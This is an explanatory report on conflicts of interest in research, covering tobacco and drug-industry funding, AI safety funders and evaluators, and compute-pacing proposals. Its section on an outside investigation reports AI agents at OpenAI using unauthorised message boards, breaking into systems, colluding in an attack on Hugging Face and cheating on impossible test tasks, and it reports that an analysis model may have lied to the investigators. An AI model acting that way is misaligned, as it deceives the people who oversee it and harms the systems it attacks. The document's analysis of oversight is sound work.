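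Much of the research the tobacco industry funded was sound, but it mostly avoided the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer. In a 1958 document quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers said that nearly all the projects the board supported had no direct relation to smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the law firm Covington & Burling described most of the research as "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory".

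A funder can get this result without forbidding anything, and even by accident, if it invites good scientists to propose whatever interests them. At a 1968 meeting, an official from the US National Institutes of Health said that his agency, too, had received few proposals directly on smoking and health, and that it got specific answers more reliably by hiring someone to find them. The council tried this in the 1970s, spending about $15 million on research contracts, nearly $12 million of it on exposing mice to cigarette smoke. That was the most direct work it paid for, but all the contracts together came to less than 5% of its spending. Even so, the president of American Tobacco complained in 1977 that the shift to contracts "bastardizes a fine concept of objectivity".

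The grants alone therefore don't prove bad faith. The better evidence is what the companies knew at the time. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled, in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, that the companies had falsely denied the harms of smoking for decades, even though they had recognised the link with disease in their own documents. She called the research committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle". She also examined the council's "Special Projects", which involved the industry's lawyers and are not included in McAllister's totals. She wrote that the lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" in the fraud (quoted in CNNMoney, 2006).

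An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al.* (2009) notes that the appeals court did not uphold liability for the council, which had disbanded. The remaining fraud finding is therefore against the cigarette companies, for the whole campaign that included the council.

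The council did not stop scientists from reaching a consensus that smoking caused disease, which the Surgeon General's report set out in 1964. The campaign did delay public acceptance and regulation, but the effect of the grants is hard to separate from that of the advertising, lobbying and false statements. Universities kept taking the money long after 1964. *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (Science, 1996) described the industry as a large and growing source of support for basic biomedical research. The council closed only after a legal settlement in 1998, by which time whistleblowers and lawsuits had made many internal documents public.

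### Medicines

Drug companies, by contrast, usually study the question that matters most, whether the drug works. They also pay for most of the research. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Devji and Busse, 2017) reports that the drug and device industry funds six times more clinical trials than the US government, and that agreements restricting what academic authors can publish are common.

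The best evidence on how company sponsorship affects results is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It expresses the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27, for example, means that a result is 27% more common in the company-sponsored studies.

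| Outcome in company-sponsored studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

These ratios imply that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would too. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 company-sponsored ones would. Company-sponsored studies also had conclusions that matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83). The result on harms is too uncertain to support a finding either way.

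The company-sponsored studies were about as good as the others at randomly assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is a bias that the standard quality checks don't detect. Their list of possible sources, in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), includes the choice of question, the design, the analysis and "spin" in the write-up. For instance, a company can run an impeccable trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor.

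Company-funded trials might also get better results because companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs they expect to succeed, and some of those drugs really are better. Comparing sponsors can't fully separate this effect from bias, so the senior author's phrase "definitive evidence" is stronger than the review's own evidence grades, which were moderate and low. But better drugs can't easily explain the mismatch between results and conclusions, because it appears within the studies themselves.

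Researchers found the pattern in drug research by sorting published studies by sponsor, without needing anyone to expose a cover-up. This method would not have worked for lead, because there were hardly any independent studies to compare with Kehoe's. It would also have missed most of the problem with the tobacco council, whose grantees published sound papers on other subjects.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

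Critics of AI companies usually compare them to tobacco companies. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) argues that AI companies could use the same tactics because they do a large share of the research on AI safety and have become more secretive about the results. But it also notes an important difference from tobacco, in that some leading figures in AI publicise the risks of their own products. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training on safety grounds, which a cigarette company would have been unlikely to do.

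That difference removes the central element of the tobacco case, at least for the risks that AI companies talk about. The tobacco companies' fraud consisted of denying in public what they recognised in private. A company that has warned about catastrophic AI can't easily campaign to persuade people that the danger doesn't exist. No court has made a finding like Kessler's about an AI company and severe risks, and no comparable archive of internal documents exists. The lack of documents proves little, however, since the tobacco papers took decades to emerge.

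An industry can also draw attention away from one danger by admitting another, as the lead industry did in 1925. Everyone at that year's conference agreed that the deaths in the plants had to stop, and Kehoe talked at length about protecting the workers. Ethyl promised to solve that problem voluntarily and later adopted the recommended safety measures. Nriagu argues that the companies needed to keep the danger to workers, which they could fix, separate from the danger to the public, which could have led to a ban. An AI company could likewise be frank about future catastrophes while avoiding research on how its chatbots affect users today. The small number of company papers on persuasion and other behavioural risks would fit this pattern.

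Equating alignment research with the tobacco council's research would be unfair, because most of the council's grants paid for biology that could not settle whether smoking kills, while alignment research addresses the danger that AI companies warn about. To show that an AI company diverted research as the tobacco industry did, a critic would need evidence that the company steered money away from a question because it feared the answer.

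The parallel with industry control of research is closer in some areas of AI than in others. AI has no single equivalent of Kehoe, since several rival companies and universities do safety research. But each company holds the usage records for its own products. Even if it admits other risks, it can demand proof that those products harm users while holding most of what researchers would need to find that proof. Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later said that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

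Doctors had seen lead poison people for centuries before anyone put it in petrol, but some of the harms that people predict from AI have no such history. It is reasonable to ask for evidence before restricting a useful product, though Hiscott thinks policymakers should not wait for clear proof of harm. The history of leaded petrol supports the more modest conclusion that a company should not be able to insist on proof while also controlling who can look for it.

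A company can bias the design and reporting of research without denying that its product has risks. Drug companies openly list their products' side effects, yet the studies they sponsor still tend to favour them. An AI company can likewise acknowledge serious risks and still choose tests that its model is likely to pass. Hiscott cites reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public benchmark and released a different version. That benchmark measured performance, but a company could do the same with a safety test.

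Medicines are therefore a better comparison than tobacco for most AI safety research, because the products are useful, their makers know them best, and much of the research is competent and addresses the right question. But the review's figures for drug research can't be applied to AI. Its firmest result is about whether drugs work, while a safety test is more like a study of harms, for which Lundh and colleagues had only four papers and no clear answer. Measuring any bias in AI safety research would require comparing company-funded and independent tests of the same models.

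Hiscott also mentions a more cynical interpretation of the warnings, which is that AI leaders stress or even exaggerate the dangers to present themselves as the only people who can deal with them. Regulators might then rely on the companies for guidance and give them more control over their own oversight. The tobacco companies could hardly have tried this while denying that there was a danger, but Kehoe gained much of his authority in a similar way, as the industry's expert on a hazard that everybody acknowledged. An AI executive's warnings are weak evidence for this theory, because a sincere executive would give the same ones. Better evidence would be whether the company lets outsiders check its work when the results might hurt it.

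## Donors and evaluators who depend on the AI companies they examine

AI companies now let some outsiders check their work. Many of these outsiders belong to nonprofits, which are likely to get a growing share of their money from people who own stock in AI companies. Even evaluators who refuse this money need a company's permission to see its unreleased models and internal records.

### Who pays for AI safety nonprofits

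The biggest funder in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that it has directed about $7 billion to various causes since 2014. Nearly all of that money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in October 2025 the grantmaker acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged other donors to correct its blind spots.

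Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. AI safety shares the other half with causes such as animal welfare, so it must receive well under $1 billion. Single grants can still be very large for the nonprofits that receive them. In November 2025, Coefficient awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $26 million from Coefficient in 2026, most of it in a single grant in October.

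How far Coefficient's own money depends on AI is harder to establish. Any shares that Moskovitz and Tuna still hold in Meta, formerly Facebook, would give them a financial stake in the industry, because Meta develops AI models. But neither The Next Web nor Transformer reports what the couple own today. Coefficient began funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it can't have taken up the cause to protect an investment in either company.

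### Charity in the form of AI shares

The next wave of donations will depend on AI companies much more directly. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In early 2026, Forbes estimated that each held about 1.8% of the company. If they still held that much at the listing, their pledges would be worth about $150 billion, more than 20 times what Coefficient has ever given.

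Transformer describes nothing that would legally oblige the founders to keep their word, though they may well do so. Some, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, have also signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income, but that pledge isn't legally binding either. The founders can presumably choose the recipients themselves, or they could leave the choice to an adviser such as Coefficient, which is looking for outside donors with more than $250,000 a year to give.

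In October 2026 Anthropic made a separate pledge as a company, announcing plans for a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, which would be worth $75 billion at the listing valuation. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and that Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving. Olson does not name anyone who will choose the recipients, but the owner of a company can normally decide who runs it. Anthropic could probably also change its plans for a fund it owns more easily than it could take back a gift to an independent charity.

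The fund may not pay for much AI safety work. Anthropic has said publicly that its safety research would mostly continue inside the company, and it named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use for the fund. Safety nonprofits may gain more from the company's founders and employees. Anthropic says about half its staff take part in donation matching, and it matched early hires' donations three to one.

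The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation already owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion, so OpenAI's charitable money does not depend on a promise. The foundation runs its own giving and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. It can also appoint OpenAI's board, so the same organisation is a major donor, a major shareholder and the body meant to hold the company to its mission.

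Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion. Ransohoff thought the annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. But The Next Web points out that a crash in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI companies. At the same time, a company short of money might be tempted to take more risks.

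### What a damaging report could cost a donor

Suppose a foundation has a $10 billion endowment, with 60% of it in shares of one AI company. It gives $20 million to an evaluator, who publishes a report so damaging that the company's share price falls 10%. The foundation's $6 billion holding loses $600 million, or 30 times what it gave the evaluator. If the foundation spends 5% of its endowment each year, its annual budget falls from $500 million to $470 million. With only 10% of its endowment in the company, it would have lost $100 million.

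The real holdings are larger and less diversified. If they fell 10% in value, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $13 billion on its OpenAI stake, which is 13 times the minimum it plans to spend this year. Anthropic's fund would lose $7.5 billion.

These sums show the size of the incentive, but they are not evidence that any donor acts on it. Few safety reports would move a share price by 10%. A donor who has promised to give the money away loses less personally than an ordinary investor, and one who is worried about catastrophe may consider a warning worth the loss. A serious accident would also lower the share price, so a long-term shareholder has some reason to want problems found early. A foundation can remove most of its conflict of interest by selling its shares.

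Donors are more likely to influence the field through their choice of recipients, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation of drug research. Transformer predicts that Anthropic's staff will favour groups that do alignment research or run the tests Anthropic's safety policy relies on, and will give little to groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI. The founders of the alignment and testing groups often share a background with Anthropic's employees, many of whom come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

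Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has gone further and accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient could just as easily have refused because it thinks a pause is unrealistic or PauseAI is ineffective. An outsider can't tell from one rejection which motive was the real one. A better test would be whether Coefficient's grantees generally become less critical of companies in which its donors hold shares, but nobody seems to have measured that.

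Berger denies that Coefficient works for the industry. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told the news site Semafor. He argued that philanthropy has a natural role in building safeguards because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want [AI companies] regulating themselves". He also noted that government safety institutes in the United States and Britain had struggled to keep staff. This is a good argument for having private donors, but it doesn't address donors whose wealth consists of shares in the companies being examined.

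There is at least one sign that Coefficient tolerates criticism. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published an article that disclosed this funding, set out the conflicts of interest around Coefficient, and printed Elmore's accusation.

Anthropic has acknowledged the problem too. Its safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's latest version and earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might become its reviewers.

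METR, which tests frontier models and reviews companies' safety claims, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. According to its donation page, it also refuses gifts from other employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction, and relies on "a wide range of independent donors". Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees.

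Although METR refuses the companies' money, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. A well-regarded evaluator can therefore do without funding from the companies it examines, at least while other donors are this generous.

### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

Company money can undermine trust in an evaluation even when nobody has shown that the results are wrong, as happened with Epoch AI. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch AI did not say so publicly until December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

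Epoch AI then said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier. It said OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch AI was holding back to check results independently. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to be open with its contributors.

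No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its promise. But people reading about o3's score had no way of knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, so a misleading score would mainly have made o3 look better at mathematics than it was. The same arrangement for a safety test would be more serious, because a company that had seen the questions could train a model to pass without making it any safer.

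Disclosure would have been easy and would have solved much of the problem. Epoch AI now lists every donor of $70,000 or more, so readers can consider its funding when they judge its work.

### How OpenAI set the terms of an outside investigation

Evaluators who refuse a company's money still need access to its models and records. The company can decide which ones they see, how long they have, which questions they may investigate and what they may publish. Evaluators who want to be invited back therefore have a reason to avoid offending the company.

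METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, describes in unusual detail what OpenAI allowed the investigators to do. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom METR had hired as a contractor.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. By OpenAI's account, its models had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into its systems after July 13, but both were out of scope. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the models did and why. These questions did not cover the matters that bear most on OpenAI's own responsibility: how effective its safeguards were, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether its planned fixes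 would work.

OpenAI also asked for one of the seven questions, whether the test the models had been taking contributed to their behaviour. The investigators found that it had, because many of the tasks were impossible and the models looked for ways to cheat. The question was sensible, and the answer is useful to anyone who designs tests, but the answer also shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI's training methods, which the investigators couldn't examine.

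The team's first visit lasted two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. They started with about 285 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning, and on the last visit OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196, which made the final report much more complete. The investigators praised OpenAI for this, with good reason. But they could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so a less helpful company could have left them with only the first batch.

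They also depended on OpenAI's technology. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis. The same model had been responsible for a small part of the attack. The investigators found that it made mistakes and often described the other models' behaviour too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

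METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. That is less than 1% of the $71 million METR had recently raised, and it used all of the free access to examine OpenAI's data, so the contribution is hard to see as a bribe.

The terms on publication matter more. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they marked.

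In a footnote, METR admitted that it depends on good working relationships with companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after serious incidents. It said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by the report's substantive claims and conclusions.

This is the best evidence so far that dependence on access changes what an evaluator publishes, because it comes from the evaluator. It does not establish capture, since outsiders cannot compare the drafts and the published findings still reflected badly on OpenAI. About 1,200 of its AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's reason for being tactful was also partly in the public interest, because a blunt report that ended all such investigations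 would leave everyone knowing less. But an evaluator can use the same reasoning to justify softening almost any finding.

The Redwood connection is less troubling than it may look. One of the three investigators came from Redwood, which relies heavily on a single donor, but that donor is Coefficient, not OpenAI. In October 2026, a Redwood employee and a METR employee published the results of three weeks spent attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to METR, they found several new vulnerabilities. Their work suggests that the August investigation had not made either group afraid to embarrass OpenAI.

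### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators would depend less on short invitations if they had a permanent place in the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is the only way to test models properly from outside. Outside groups used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research points out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models internally. Apollo Research is an evaluator and hopes to become an embedded one, so it has an interest in the idea, but its point about timing is correct.

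Anthropic's Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier AI company should have embedded evaluators with employee-like access. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors some banking regulators place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants future legislation on frontier AI to include embedded evaluators, alongside his proposals for slowing its development.

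Anthropic started on its own in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the arrangement with METR and explained that the company could not publish everything, because some information would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it would show the information to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

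Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. The company can't veto their conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Readers might therefore get METR's conclusions without all the evidence for them.

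Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it plainly is not. METR is too small for the task, Gyges argues, and Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it. METR also isn't independent in the way an accountant has to be. It has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A rule against company donations can't prevent cultural capture through ties like these.

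Gyges is right about the comparison with banking. A bank can't remove a government supervisor for writing an unwelcome report, but Anthropic could end METR's access. Doing so would embarrass Anthropic after such a public promise, and METR could say publicly what had happened, so the arrangement puts some pressure on the company. That pressure would probably be weakest during a crisis, when Anthropic might have most to hide. A law of the kind Amodei wants could remove the company's discretion, depending on how legislators wrote it.

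METR's published work suggests that it can provide some meaningful check on AI companies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning of AI speeding up its own development. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted information.

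METR had also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems in early 2026 and reported several new weaknesses. These examples show that an evaluator can rely on a company for access and still criticise it publicly, but they can't show how much criticism METR left out or whether it would have been as frank about a finding that threatened a major product launch.

People with other ties to the companies have been blunter. Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI wrote a paper on automated AI research with co-authors who included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. The day after it came out, Chan said of the companies that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He told reporters that the companies often ran models internally without their usual safeguards, and that published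 safety tests might not reflect how the models were used. Chan did not need a company's approval to hold a press briefing, so he may have found it easier to speak plainly than the investigators at OpenAI did.

Independence would matter less if evaluators could follow agreed methods and let others check the results. Detailed standards constrain an accountant's judgment, but AI safety has few such standards. Writing in a personal capacity a month after the Hugging Face report, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" while researchers lack settled tests for loss of control. A model may do well on existing tests because its training taught it to game them. The public must then trust the evaluator's judgment, while much of the evidence stays inside the company. Cotra proposes publishing more of that evidence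 so that other researchers can debate it and develop better standards.

The US government has meanwhile encouraged other companies to bring in outsiders. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

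The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

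This would extend outside checks to companies that have been less open than Anthropic, but it could also bring back the financial dependence that METR has avoided. A company normally pays the auditor it hires, and the auditor hopes to keep the contract. The agreement also remains voluntary, and Stan reports that it sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, then delay the end of the audit for as long as it liked.

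## How proposals to redirect AI companies' compute would work

None of the deadlines in the White House accord limits how fast a company may build more powerful models. Many of the companies' own employees wanted governments to be able to set such limits. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could learn to control it.

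In a letter, employees at the world's biggest AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. They argued that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. The letter did not say what the tools should be. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a demand to slow down, which is more than the signatories asked for.

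### Why compute became the lever

About a week later, AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, suggested four options in *How to pace the US frontier*: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using the newest models to do AI research, and a legal limit on the risk a company may run.

The group thought the risk limit would be best if governments could run it well. But it would depend on assessors' opinions, and nobody could prove that an opinion was biased. A share of compute is a number that an auditor can check, and the same limit on that share can apply to every frontier company. Companies can also keep earning money from the chips they move off capability research.

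In this early version, a company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the company would have to publish the code and results from that 25%. If it used the chips for capability research instead, it would fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors. However, a company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore suggested starting the safety minimum at around 5% and raising it later.

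Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that regulators who choose some other way to slow AI down still need to know how companies use their compute. Suppose a law bans companies from using a new model for research until it is three months old. A company could obey the law on the chips auditors know about and break it on others. To enforce the ban, auditors would need a full account of the company's chips and how they were used.

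Lifland also argues against delaying only the big training runs. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, and the company could apply them all at once when it ended. Lifland calls this a "software overhang". Other countries could also steal the unused improvements. Limiting the compute available for all capability research would also slow the discovery of new algorithms.

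### From a log of every job to a cap

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project set out a more detailed plan. It starts with verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a company regularly reports what it used its compute for and an independent auditor checks the report.

The company would first log every job on its chips. For a research experiment, the log would record who ran it, when, on what kind of chip, for how many GPU-hours, and with what code and data. It would also link to any jobs or AI agents that the experiment started. For a customer's request, the log would record which model answered, how much text the model processed, and whether any of that text was later used in training. It would include the conversation only if the company was allowed to keep it.

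The company would then convert its chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs using a mixture of AI and human judgment. Anything that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. This rule is strict, because much useful safety research also improves capabilities somewhat. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many borderline cases, so a company could mislabel some of its research. Idle chips, such as spares and new machines not yet in use, would go in a separate category.

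Next, the company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. Larsen and Dean want false reports to have legal consequences. They would start by putting the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial reports or cover them with a dedicated regulation.

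Finally, an outside auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean think this basic version could not stop a company under strong pressure to cheat, so they propose extra measures.

Disclosure alone would not slow anything. The second part of the plan, compute reallocation, would limit capability research and move the chips to other uses. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with an imaginary company.

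| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (AI monitors that look for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Serving customers whose data goes into training | 2% | 1% |

Larsen and Dean also give totals of 66% and 20% for capability work, which include the customer data used in training. (They don't state the 1% in the last row, but it is the difference between 19% and 20%.)

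In this example, capability work loses 46 percentage points of the company's compute. Customers get 32 of them, safeguard classifiers get seven and other research gets seven. So about 70% of the redirected compute goes to customers and only about 15% to research that doesn't make models more capable. For a company with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had in 2025, the seven points for other research would still be about 119,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the compute OpenAI had in 2023.

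Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use the term to mean a rapid acceleration in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar delay. A capped company would keep buying chips, so its capability research would keep growing, but from a lower level. If its total compute doubled every six months, cutting the share used for capability research from 66% to 15% would delay the growth of its capability compute by about 13 months. This is only a rough estimate, because it ignores better algorithms and AI's own contribution to research.

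Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They say they published the plan quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

A much longer delay would be hard for the United States to manage alone. The AI Futures Project estimated in its earlier proposal that China was four to eight months behind and would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than four to eight months because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms.

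A cap would also leave the company with all the chips it owns or rents, which it could quickly move back to capability research if the cap ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this a compute overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They point out that almost every way of slowing AI leaves an overhang of some kind, and that the extra time may still be worth having.

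### Whether customers or capability research should pay for safety

Larsen and Dean would take compute from capability research and give most of it to customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether safety research should instead get its compute from customers. In Gan's model, a company divides its compute among three uses:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capability research, s is the share for safety research and i is the share for customers.

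The pace of capability research depends on how good the company's current models are at research, and on the square root of the compute they have to work with:

pace = research productivity × √(x × total compute)

Because of the square root, halving x reduces the pace to about 71% of what it was. Gan's scenario covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from the point where AI can fully automate coding to the point where it beats top human experts at practically everything. If a company halved its capability share throughout this period, it would finish only 4.1 months late, partly because its total compute doubles every six months.

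Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The danger of permanently losing control of AI is greater with more capable models. Part of it grows with each month spent at a given level of capability, and part comes from each increase in capability, however fast the company makes it. Gan adds up these dangers over the whole period to get a total hazard H, then converts it into a probability of catastrophe with the formula 1 − e^(−H). Reducing the probability from 75% to 51% means roughly halving the hazard, from about 1.39 to about 0.71.

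In the main comparisons, a regulator tries to minimize the hazard under two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and the company can reach each level of capability no more than 12 months late.

| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
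| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers pay, most safety research done early | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |

Doing the safety research early helps because the knowledge then protects against more of the future danger. Customers also lose less, since at that stage the company has fewer chips and its models are less useful to them.

The fall from 75% to 51% depends on the model's assumptions and is not evidence of what would happen in reality. The 75% comes from an example that the AI Futures Project made up to show how risk limits could work. Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, a number based on another figure from the same example. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, that the danger ends with the takeoff period, and that the company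 follows the rules and has no aims of its own. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best policy that takes compute only from customers cuts it to 14%.

Gan's explanation of who should give up compute is more useful than these probabilities. Taking compute from customers doesn't slow capability research, whereas taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up after the takeoff period.

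How much that wait would hurt customers depends on whether they could use those chips. If they could use all of them, their share would rise to 95% after the takeoff period. For each unit of service customers lose, taking compute from them would then remove 0.084 units of hazard, while taking it from capability research would remove only 0.062, so the compute should come from customers. If customers could use none of the freed chips, their share would stay at 45%. Taking compute from capability research would then remove 0.111 units, making it the better source. In the baseline, capability research is the better source when customers' share after the takeoff period is below 63.5%, and customers are the better source when it is above that.

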